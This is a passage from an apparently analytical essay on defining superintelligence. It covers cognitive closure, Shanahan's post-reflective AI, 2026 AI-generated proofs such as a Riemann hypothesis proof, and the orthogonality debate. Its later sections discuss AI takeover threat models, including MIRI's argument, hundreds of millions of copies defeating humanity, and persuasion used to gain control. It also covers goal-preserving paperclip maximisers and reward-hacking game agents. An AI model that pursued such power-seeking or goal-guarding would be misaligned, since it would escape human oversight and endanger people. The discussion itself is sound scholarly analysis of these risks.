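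His main example is consciousness, and the argument has five steps:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how the brain produces conscious experience.
2. Looking inward makes us aware of our experiences, but it tells us nothing about the brain.
3. Observing the brain shows us cells, chemicals and electrical signals, but never an experience.
4. Reasoning from those observations doesn't help, because the concepts we introduce to explain physical data are themselves physical.
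5. We have no other way to reach the property, so our minds are closed to it.

McGinn also cites the history of the subject, in which he sees "the monotonous recurrence of the same unsatisfactory alternatives" (quoted in Shanahan, *Satori Before Singularity*, 2012). But a long stalemate is weak evidence of closure. Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before a proof appeared in November 2026.

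The fourth step is the most doubtful. Physicists have introduced concepts, such as fields and curved space, that are very different from anything they observed. McGinn can reply that those concepts still explain only physical events. But a theory of consciousness would also have to explain what people report about their experiences, and nobody knows what concepts that might lead to.

The comparison with animals supports closure even if the argument about consciousness fails. The linguist Noam Chomsky gives the example of a maze in which a rat has to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Rats learn many mazes, but he thinks practice would never teach them this one, because they can't form the concept of a prime number. Our brains evolved too, mostly to solve survival problems, so it would be surprising if they could grasp everything.

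The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that an animal can't even understand the questions it can't answer. People can state the problem of consciousness, and language lets us combine ideas into new questions without limit. That is an important difference, but we might still be unable to understand the answers to some questions we can ask. There may also be questions we can't ask at all, and nobody could give an example of one.

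If people came to understand and accept a theory of consciousness, McGinn would be wrong about his main example, even if an AI had discovered the theory. The general claim of closure, that some problems are beyond human understanding, would survive because its supporters could always point to another unsolved problem. That makes the claim very hard to refute, and so harder to support with evidence.

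### Shanahan's four conditions

McGinn describes something a higher mind might know. Shanahan, an AI researcher, tries to describe the mind itself. He borrows Chalmers's term AI+, for an AI above the human level, but redefines it so that making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous isn't enough to produce one. The definition therefore excludes Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence.

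He distinguishes four conditions of mind by how they handle the difference between how things seem and how they are:

| Condition | Who is in it | Appearance and reality |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reflective | Infants and many, perhaps all, other animals | Cannot tell the two apart |
| Pre-reflective | People who have never been drawn to philosophy | Can investigate how things are, and knows it can be mistaken |
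| Reflective | Someone who has read Descartes, or just seen *The Matrix* | Has wondered whether everything might be an illusion |
| Post-reflective | Perhaps a few people, and possibly some future AI | Has worked through such questions and is free of them |

Going from pre-reflective to reflective takes no new ability. Anyone who can discover that a stick in water only looks bent can wonder whether all experience misleads in the same way. Shanahan finds this thought in Plato and the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi* as well as in Descartes. A person who takes it seriously can be certain only of their own thinking, and so pictures a self that is cut off from the world. They must then explain how that self relates to a physical brain. Some philosophers answer that the mind is physical and others that it can't be, and neither side wins.

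Shanahan agrees with McGinn that this stalemate reveals a limit of the human mind, but he disagrees about the cause. McGinn thinks we are unable to form the right concept, while Shanahan blames a habit of assuming that a question like "What is consciousness?" has a definite answer, just as "Is a tomato a fruit?" does. Evidence can settle the question about tomatoes, but no evidence seems able to settle the one about consciousness, and redefining the word would not satisfy us.

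A post-reflective mind has confronted these questions for a long time and is no longer troubled by them. Shanahan models this kind of mind on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein and certain Buddhist texts. In one of the Buddhist texts, an ascetic asks the Buddha ten questions, including whether there is life after death. The Buddha declines to answer any of them and says that an enlightened person has done away with "positions". A post-reflective person would live much as other people do. But she would not worry about whether she would survive having her mind copied into a computer, because she would no longer think of herself as a bounded thing that either survives or doesn't.

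Shanahan argues that evolution made this very hard for us, because our minds developed to keep an individual alive. An AI might have no such history. He takes up the philosopher John Campbell's idea of creatures that often split in two, like amoebae, and often merge, combining their memories. Creatures that did this constantly could never finish a train of thought, so he imagines stable periods in between. They could do science and wonder whether everything was an illusion, but they would have little use for the idea of a lasting self. They would conclude only that there is thought, not "I think", as Descartes did. Such a life would be easier for programs than for animals, since computers can copy and join memories.

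He concedes that a few people might also get there after decades of mental training, but he finds little reliable evidence that anyone has. He thinks it would require reorganising the mind so radically that we would have to call the result pathological.

The concession is hard to reconcile with his own definition. A human mind running a thousand times faster could fit 30 years of training into 11 days. He can reply that speed alone would not be enough, since most people could train forever without succeeding. But if even one person has succeeded, the post-reflective condition is within human reach.

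According to Shanahan, an AI of only human intelligence could become post-reflective, and would then count as AI+. It might be no better than we are at medicine or engineering, and so fall well short of superintelligence. Whether it would be a higher mind depends on whether the questions it has abandoned have answers, because if they do, it has given up on something worth knowing.

Shanahan also suggests that this may be the only path to a mind superior in kind. He argues that creative thought probably needs a vast number of parallel processes working as one whole, that anything so unified can suffer, and that a reflective being that can suffer will want to be free of suffering. Each step of this argument is open to doubt, and he says he aims to widen the discussion, not to make predictions.

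An agreed solution to the mind–body problem would count against him, because it would show that the problem had a definite answer all along. So would a society of splitting and merging programs that found consciousness as puzzling as we do. A fair test would require training those programs without any human philosophy, since they might otherwise repeat it.

### AI proofs and their human readers

Mathematics is a better place than philosophy to look for evidence, because a computer can check a proof whether or not anybody understands it. A higher kind of mind might produce proofs that pass every check but that no mathematician could ever follow. AI systems produced many new proofs in 2026, so we can ask whether any are like this.

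*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 2026) gives a method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network, such as the cheapest cables to join a group of towns. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson reports the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify them. Nobody can simplify an argument much without understanding it, so although the AI found the method before people did, its ideas were within human understanding.

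Other proofs were much harder to read. The day after OpenAI released 372 results in October, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent many years trying to prove. She told him that it read like the work of someone on psychedelics, but she also complained of unclear passages and name-dropping, which better writing might fix. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

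### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians can predict how common prime numbers are on average. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the actual distribution of primes never strays too far from this prediction, as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. For example, there are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the standard estimate is too high by about 3,100. If the hypothesis is true, the error can never be much larger than the square root of the number we count up to, and the square root of ten billion is 100,000.

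On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library certified it a day later. They explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that several independent programs had accepted the proof and two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement.

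The theorem is true, but few people could have explained why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Mathematicians do know the outline. Riemann had linked the irregularities in the primes to the points at which a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. His hypothesis says that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three steps:

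1. Show that certain sums over the primes stay below a limit, only slightly larger than a square root, throughout long stretches of numbers.
2. Show that a zero to the right of the line would push the sums over that limit, so there are no zeros there.
3. Use a known symmetry of the function, by which any zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, to rule those out as well.

The last two steps use well-understood methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. His draft of 22 November reduces the central estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk on the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne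 on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

The proof may be easier to understand than its length suggests. Reading its 17 million lines at a line a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 140 years. Rubinstein records that on 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which would take less than eight months at the same pace. Alpöge had said that a version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later called that number a joke, gave the real length as about 60,000 pages and guessed that most of it was unnecessary (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The original length was therefore mostly due to how he and Claude wrote the proof, and is poor evidence of how hard the ideas are.

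The neuroscientist Tony Zador thinks the proof resembles Deep Blue's chess, which relied on searching much further than a person could. He writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in it that called for a new type of mathematics. If he is right, Claude's advantage was mainly speed and breadth of knowledge. But he admits that he is not a mathematician, and it is hard to say what kind of mathematics the proof needed until people understand its central estimate.

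### Solving and understanding

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. When people solved a famous problem, the solution was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify it, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. An AI can now supply the solution before anyone has the insight.

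The medallists worry about the pace of AI's ideas, but don't claim that the ideas are beyond people. If one group of experts needed a month to digest each of OpenAI's 372 results, all of them would take 31 years. Aaronson reports that on 23 November, three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture. Human understanding could keep falling further behind even if people could understand every one of these proofs.

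Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for explaining why a result is true, much as they now get credit for proving it first. This would help with the shortage of explanations if people can understand them, and so far there is no good reason to doubt that they can.

It is also unclear who has to understand a proof before it counts as understood. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. If understanding requires one person to grasp the whole argument, human mathematics passed that limit long before AI did, but the limit is much higher if a community can share the work.

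De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than the medallists and argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable as well as correct. That is a reasonable standard for mathematics but a poor test for higher minds. If "intelligible" means intelligible to people, an argument no human could follow would not count as a proof, however well a higher mind understood it.

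Some theorems have no proof short enough for a person to read. In a system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, if a computer could calculate from a statement's length a limit on the length of its shortest proof, it could decide whether the statement was provable by checking every text up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement, so no such limit can be calculated, and some short statements must have only enormously long proofs. A faster mind with more memory could read some of the proofs that we can't, but others would be too long for any physical mind. New axioms or concepts can make some of these proofs short, as the colours of the squares do for the chessboard. A higher kind of mind would need concepts of this sort that nobody could teach us.

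The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has not been public long enough to show whether it contains any ideas that humans cannot understand. If its central estimate ends up in a graduate textbook, then people were always able to understand it, and Claude only helped to find it first. Cognitive closure would look much more likely if, in 20 years, AI systems could still teach the estimate to one another but no human student had managed to learn it.

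## Is greater intelligence the same as greater reason or wisdom?

A mind that could find any proof we asked for might still be a poor judge of which proofs, or which other things, are worth having. Suppose a woman wants to own more traffic cones than anyone else. Her instrumental intelligence is her skill at getting them. Rationality, as psychologists use the word, also requires sound beliefs and choices, so she should count her cones honestly and not keep a leaking warehouse just because she has already paid to repair the roof. Wisdom would include asking whether collecting cones is a good use of her life.

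A definition of superintelligence could require greater intelligence, reason or wisdom. Bostrom included "general wisdom" in his 1998 definition but later dropped it, and most other definitions also leave it out.

### Bostrom's instrumental sense

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He needs this sense for his orthogonality thesis that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards something else, as earning money usually is. On this view, an AI could be far more intelligent than we are and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

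The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how common they would be. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets it as the claim that training a very intelligent system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This is much weaker than claiming that intelligence and goals will be unrelated in the systems people build.

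Bostrom separates intelligence from reason with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an hour of agony on Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday, although he would hate the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday came. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be brilliant at carrying out his plans either way. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could therefore be unreasonable by Parfit's standard.

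He prefers the narrower definition because he wants to predict what systems will do, and a machine with no good sense could still be very powerful.

### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that good predictors agree with one another but good steerers need not.

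Suppose the sky has an 80% chance of being blue tomorrow, and we train a program to give probabilities. If its reward is the probability it gave to whatever happens, an honest answer earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The supplement gives 0.64, which omits the second term.) But the program earns 0.8 by claiming to be certain, so it learns to exaggerate. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability removes the problem:

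| Answer | Average reward using the probability | Average reward using its natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% blue | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 90% blue | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| 100% blue | 0.80 | Minus infinity |

Logarithmic scores also add up correctly when we split a question about whether tomorrow will be blue and dry into one about colour and one about rain. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, no other scoring rule has both advantages. Since there is one good way to score predictions and one reality to check them against, minds with the same information should give increasingly similar answers as they improve.

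Steering has no common standard of success, because success depends on what the agent wants. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled while pursuing different outcomes, and we can't tell whether a diner who gets a pineapple pizza ordered well until we know whether she likes pineapple. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that never wastes resources acts as if it had probabilities for its beliefs and a utility function, which assigns a number to how much it wants each outcome. The theorem doesn't restrict what the agent wants.

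This account requires sound beliefs as well as skill at reaching goals. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they must be sour. If he later refuses to buy the same grapes cheaply, his failure at steering has distorted his prediction of how they taste, and he goes without something he wanted. But the account doesn't include judging whether grapes are worth wanting.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that including steering in the definition assumes what Yudkowsky and Soares need to prove, that an intelligent system will try to shape the world. Google Maps predicts how long a journey will take but can't drive the car. The supplement partly answers this by arguing that very good prediction itself takes steering. A physicist, for example, has to plan experiments and may have to find stronger magnets halfway through. This shows that a great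 predictor must choose how to learn, but not that it would want to do anything else with the world. The objection is therefore fair against anyone who infers ambition from intelligence alone, but it doesn't count against the claim that a system that does steer could steer almost anywhere.

### Intelligence tests and biased reasoning

Among humans, sound belief depends less on measured intelligence than one might expect. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that intelligence tests miss much of rational thinking, which he says includes having appropriate goals, acting well on them and believing what the evidence supports.

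Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, told one group of people that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. They asked whether the United States should ban it. They told a second group that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was equally dangerous, and asked whether Germany should ban it. Both groups were judging the same danger, because the statistic actually described the Explorer.

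| Opinion | German car in the United States | American car in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Keep it off the streets | 73.7% | 39.2% |

Psychologists call this tendency to favour one's own side myside bias. Participants in the top half of the sample for intelligence showed as much of it as those in the bottom half. Some of this apparent bias might reflect a reasonable view that Germans should decide which vehicles are allowed on German roads. But in related research, Stanovich and West found similar biases on 15 other questions. Smokers, for example, were less willing to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The more intelligent participants did not show less bias on any of the 15 questions.

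The 2008 paper reports seven studies in which many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. One is the conjunction effect, in which people judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone.

However, Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, note that scores on rationality tests correlate positively with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Test design seems to explain much of the disagreement. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* explains that several biases are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a question. Someone who read both versions would probably notice the conflict.

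Instructions matter in the same way. Suppose test-takers read that everything people smoke is good for them and that people smoke cigarettes, and must decide whether it follows that cigarettes are good for them. It does, and more intelligent people are better at seeing this if they are told to ignore what they know about cigarettes. They seem better at setting a belief aside when warned to, but little better at noticing the need without a warning. Most of these studies also used university students, whose scores vary less than the public's, which tends to weaken any correlation.

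A very high score on something like an IQ test would be poor evidence that a machine was free of bias. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a stricter sense, by which a woman whose biases make her plans fail is less intelligent than her test score suggests. A machine far better than us at reaching its goals would have to be free of most biases that hindered it, though it could keep any that did not affect those goals.

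### Müller and Cannon's argument

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that a standard argument about AI uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They set the argument out like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to the survival of humanity.

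They accept the first premise only if it is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and the second only if it is about instrumental intelligence. The argument then uses "intelligence" in two senses, just as "feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark" uses "light" in two senses.

They try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they think the second is false, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to make as many paperclips as possible could come to wonder why, so a mind that greatly exceeds ours in virtually all domains should be able to do the same.

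If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Go programs are already far better than people at Go, and they are harmless because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take account of more than the game, such as the fact that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They say that a machine able to take this wider view has general intelligence, and they see no reason why it wouldn't also reflect on its own goals.

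They illustrate this with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++. They say that under the standard argument, it could have thoughts such as "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but not thoughts such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They call this distinction arbitrary.

The example of the general partly undermines their argument. She is far more flexible than the soldier, but only in how she pursues one final goal. She gives up a battle to win the war, and nothing in the example requires her to ask whether the war is worth winning.

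### Thinking about a goal without changing it

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) accepts that a superintelligence could have every thought on the list. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, he distinguishes being able to consider a statement from coming to believe it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be less likely than we are to conclude that it is. It could also consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility". If it measures utility only by games of Go won, it will conclude that killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero as long as the number of wins is unchanged.

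He then explains why an agent might reflect on a final goal and still keep it. A paperclip maximiser might wonder whether to care about ecosystems instead, but its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. If it expects a trillion paperclips from keeping its current goal and a million from changing it, it will keep its current goal.

Häggström allows exceptions. A more powerful AI might capture the paperclip maximiser and order it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser will change its goal, but only because doing so leaves more paperclips.

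When Müller and Cannon presented their paper online, readers raised similar objections. Müller answered that intelligence comes in degrees of generality, and that intelligence general enough to threaten humanity would be too general for orthogonality to hold. One reader offered AIXI, an ideal agent that maximizes reward, as an example of a superintelligence with a fixed goal. Müller agreed with another reader that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all. That is true, but AIXI still gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, so by at least one well-known measure an agent can be maximally intelligent without that ability.

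He also said that, as he and Cannon interpret the orthogonality thesis, an agent could not even consider whether a world with more pleasure and less pain is better. This interpretation seems wrong. Bostrom's thesis is about which goals can go with which levels of intelligence, and it doesn't limit what an agent can think about. Dung (2024) makes the same point in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and not care about following their recommendations.

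So Müller and Cannon haven't shown that the argument is invalid. If a mind can be good at all kinds of thinking, including ethics, and still have a bad final goal, then both premises can use the general sense of intelligence. Whether the second premise is true depends on whether such a mind is possible and how likely one is.

Häggström's case on that question is weaker than it first appears. His paperclip maximiser keeps its goal because he has described it as an agent that judges everything by paperclips, and he admits that this is a little circular. It isn't obvious that people have a fixed final goal of this kind. Häggström suggests that we change our goals because we are confused about what we want, and his nearest human example of an AI's dedication to its goal is a heroin addict who robs his mother. Müller conceded that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals relate to one another,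 or of whether some goal must stay fixed for an agent to judge the rest.

### Whether goals would survive reflection

Recent work has focused on whether an agent would keep its final goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Suppose the paperclip maximiser does everything it should to make paperclips until noon, then drops that goal. From then on it has no reason to make paperclips, so it never fails to take the means to a goal while it has that goal.

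Critics reply that a paperclip maximiser would not choose to drop its goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. This is a good reply if the machine judges all its possible acts, including changes to itself, by how many paperclips they would produce. But many minds don't work like that. A man can set out to learn the violin and lose interest after a year without making any mistake in reasoning. Whether a goal lasts therefore depends on how a mind is built as well as on how intelligent it is.

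*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 forum essay, accepts that intelligence does not guarantee human values. It objects that the paperclip example assumes such a simple goal would stay the same however long the mind reflected. One reason for doubt is that beliefs and values are hard to separate. If a man whose main aim is to please the gods stops believing in them, he has to reinterpret that aim or find another. An AI that learned a great deal might similarly have to revise its goals. This is a reasonable objection to assuming that strange goals are stable, but the revised goals would not necessarily be better.

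According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence always comes with values. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Bostrom would agree about animals, since he expects even intelligent aliens to care about things like food and injury if they evolved, but he thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Even if intelligence always comes with values, those values can be bad for others, as a cat's are for mice.

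*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) found that modern language models agree with people far more than the machines in science fiction do, and suggests that this challenges the orthogonality thesis. But companies train these models on human writing and then train them further to behave well, so the result doesn't show that intelligence causes the agreement. The paper also treats the paperclip disaster as a failure to recognise what people meant, but a superintelligence could understand what they meant and still not care.

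Dung thinks the way engineers build AI systems gives some support to orthogonality. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a reward its designers specify, and engineers can train systems to excel at collecting almost any reward. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to score points by going round in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether training on any reward at all could produce broad, real-world ability. If only certain rewards worked, that would limit the goals the resulting systems could have.

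*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) considers the view that wisdom is just intelligence that looks further ahead. On this view, a truly intelligent agent would think about the long term, take account of others and avoid irreversible losses, because these affect its chances of reaching any goal. The paper answers that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false. That is true, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the thesis. The paper's distinction between accepting a goal and questioning it is more convincing. The woman with the traffic cones might plan decades ahead, treat her suppliers fairly and insure her warehouse without asking whether she should collect cones.

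### Three conceptions of intelligence in one book

Some critics make a broader charge of inconsistency against Bostrom's 2014 book. They say that he uses three conceptions of intelligence and changes between them as his argument requires:

| Bostrom's claim | Conception the critics say it needs |
|---|---|
| A machine could improve itself faster and faster | A single quantity that can grow |
| It would gain all six superpowers, such as hacking and strategising | The ability to do nearly all human cognitive tasks |
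| It could still want only paperclips | Skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends |

In their view, no single conception of intelligence makes all the claims plausible. Someone good at planning may be bad at languages, for example. A mind that could do everything people do, including writing poetry and thinking about how to live, would be very unlikely to go on wanting only paperclips.

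The best reply is that skill at reaching goals can support most of the argument if it extends to virtually all domains. A machine couldn't reliably win over voters, run companies and invent medicines without understanding language, people and science. At a high enough level, then, the third conception in the table includes most of the second. Being able to write well about the good life also doesn't guarantee wanting to live one. The critics may still be right that a paperclip maximiser of this kind is unlikely, but that is a disagreement about motives and doesn't depend on changing the meaning of "intelligence".

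Their point about growth is stronger. Bostrom illustrates rapid self-improvement with an equation that treats intelligence as one quantity. His defenders can reply that several abilities might improve together, and Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't need a single measure of intelligence if one ability, such as programming, amplifies itself and raises the others. But whether either happens depends on the particular abilities involved and doesn't follow from any definition of intelligence.

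### Hume, Kant and the better mind

Chalmers connects the dispute with an older one between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. In Hume's view, a mind can have any values, however rational it is, while in Kant's, some values are more rational than others and a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers suggests that if Kant is right and intelligence correlates with rationality, an intelligence explosion could bring a "morality explosion". He leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain.

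For greater intelligence to make a mind morally better in this way, several things would have to be true. Häggström lists three, and calls the combination a "Tall Order":

1. Moral realism: some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. Moral cognitivism, in his sense: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which things these are.
3. Moral internalism: an agent that knows what is right must act accordingly.

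Philosophers disagree about both moral realism and internalism, the view that moral judgements inherently motivate the people who make them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, against 45% for the opposite view. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements give a person some motivation, which stronger desires can override.

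Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence safe, because it is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the machine would be just as dangerous. A machine without real moral understanding could still count as a superintelligence, because the usual definition requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains. Bostrom similarly says that an agent might have perfect instrumental rationality and lack whatever faculty it needs to fully grasp moral facts.

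A 2015 essay on Oxford University Press's blog adds that even if rational minds converge on the same values, this may apply only to agents with conscious goals and plans. A machine might be extremely efficient at producing particular outcomes without having conscious goals or plans.

A weaker claim is that intelligence makes good values more likely. In a short summary of his paper, Dung mentions the observation that few great scientists supported the Nazis and that most outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria. But many of them, including Einstein, were Jewish and in danger, so their leaving is poor evidence of unusual moral insight. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis. The philosopher Peter Railton argues more convincingly that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each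 other. If so, a system that became very good at the first would normally become good at the second. Dung replies that knowing what matters morally is different from caring about it.

Even if Kant is right, a morally better mind might not be better for us. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that only pleasure has value. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have reason to turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and about a hundred billion other galaxies are used to produce pleasure. A machine that cared only about total pleasure would have to refuse, because it could produce more by converting our galaxy too.

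## What does the choice of definition change for catastrophic risk and for policy?

A machine with bad values can cause a catastrophe only if it can act on them. Most definitions of superintelligence describe far more ability than a catastrophe would require, so someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away may still have reason to worry about weaker machines. The choice of definition also matters to lawmakers and campaigners because it determines which machines a rule covers.

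### The abilities that a catastrophe requires

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has one of the most demanding definitions. In MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a superintelligence is an AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. If researchers build one with anything like current methods, MIRI expects human extinction. The argument has four steps:

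1. AI will not stop at the human level. Computers are faster than brains and can have far more memory, and engineers can redesign them. In Go, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.
2. A superintelligence would very likely pursue goals.
3. Those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. (The orthogonality thesis says only that they could be.)
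4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

The fourth step requires a machine that could win a conflict with humanity. A machine that surpassed us in all capacities could presumably do that, but so might one that surpassed us in all but a capacity irrelevant to the conflict, such as writing poetry. MIRI could reply that its definition describes where progress will lead and was never meant to set the minimum level of capability that would be dangerous.

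Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* sets a lower threshold. The systems it considers must outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy or persuasion. They must also be able to make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that even this is more than necessary. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, and thought that so many copies could defeat us even if none were cleverer than a person.

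Superhuman ability in a single field would probably not be enough to take control. A system that was superhuman at hacking and no better than a child at anything else could perhaps shut down power grids and hospitals, but it would still depend on people to supply its own computers with electricity and spare parts. If it were also superhuman at persuasion, it could get people to do whatever it couldn't do itself by paying, tricking or threatening them. This is the best reason to think that a few of Bostrom's superpowers would be enough to take control.

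One objection is that a system can't have such abilities in isolation. To persuade a minister, it has to know about politics and about the minister, and to hide a plan for months, it needs memory and self-control. This suggests that a dangerous system would have to be competent at many things, but it could be superhuman at only two or three of them and ordinary at nearly everything else.

Other catastrophes don't require the machine to have any goals of its own, because a person supplies them:

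| Catastrophe | Ability the AI needs | Whose goal it serves |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist releases a new virus | Expert knowledge of biology | The terrorist's |
| A hostile state disables another's power grid | Superhuman hacking, or many copies of a good hacker | The state's |
| An AI takes power permanently | Several strategic abilities, or a huge number of human-level copies | The AI's |

The orthogonality thesis matters only to the last of these. Even if a very intelligent machine would become moral, the first two would remain, because a machine can help a terrorist without being that intelligent.

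### Thresholds that are too high or too low

A system could be far better than anyone at hacking, persuasion and strategy, and about as good as an ordinary adult at 97 other abilities. It would lead at only 3 of these 100 abilities, so it wouldn't be a superintelligence under any definition that requires a lead at "virtually all" tasks. A law that regulated only superintelligence under such a definition would not cover it.

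A low threshold has the opposite problem. Erler and Müller count AlphaZero as superintelligent, so a law against superintelligence that followed their usage would ban a program that plays board games. No single threshold on general ability avoids both problems, because danger depends on which abilities a system has as well as how many.

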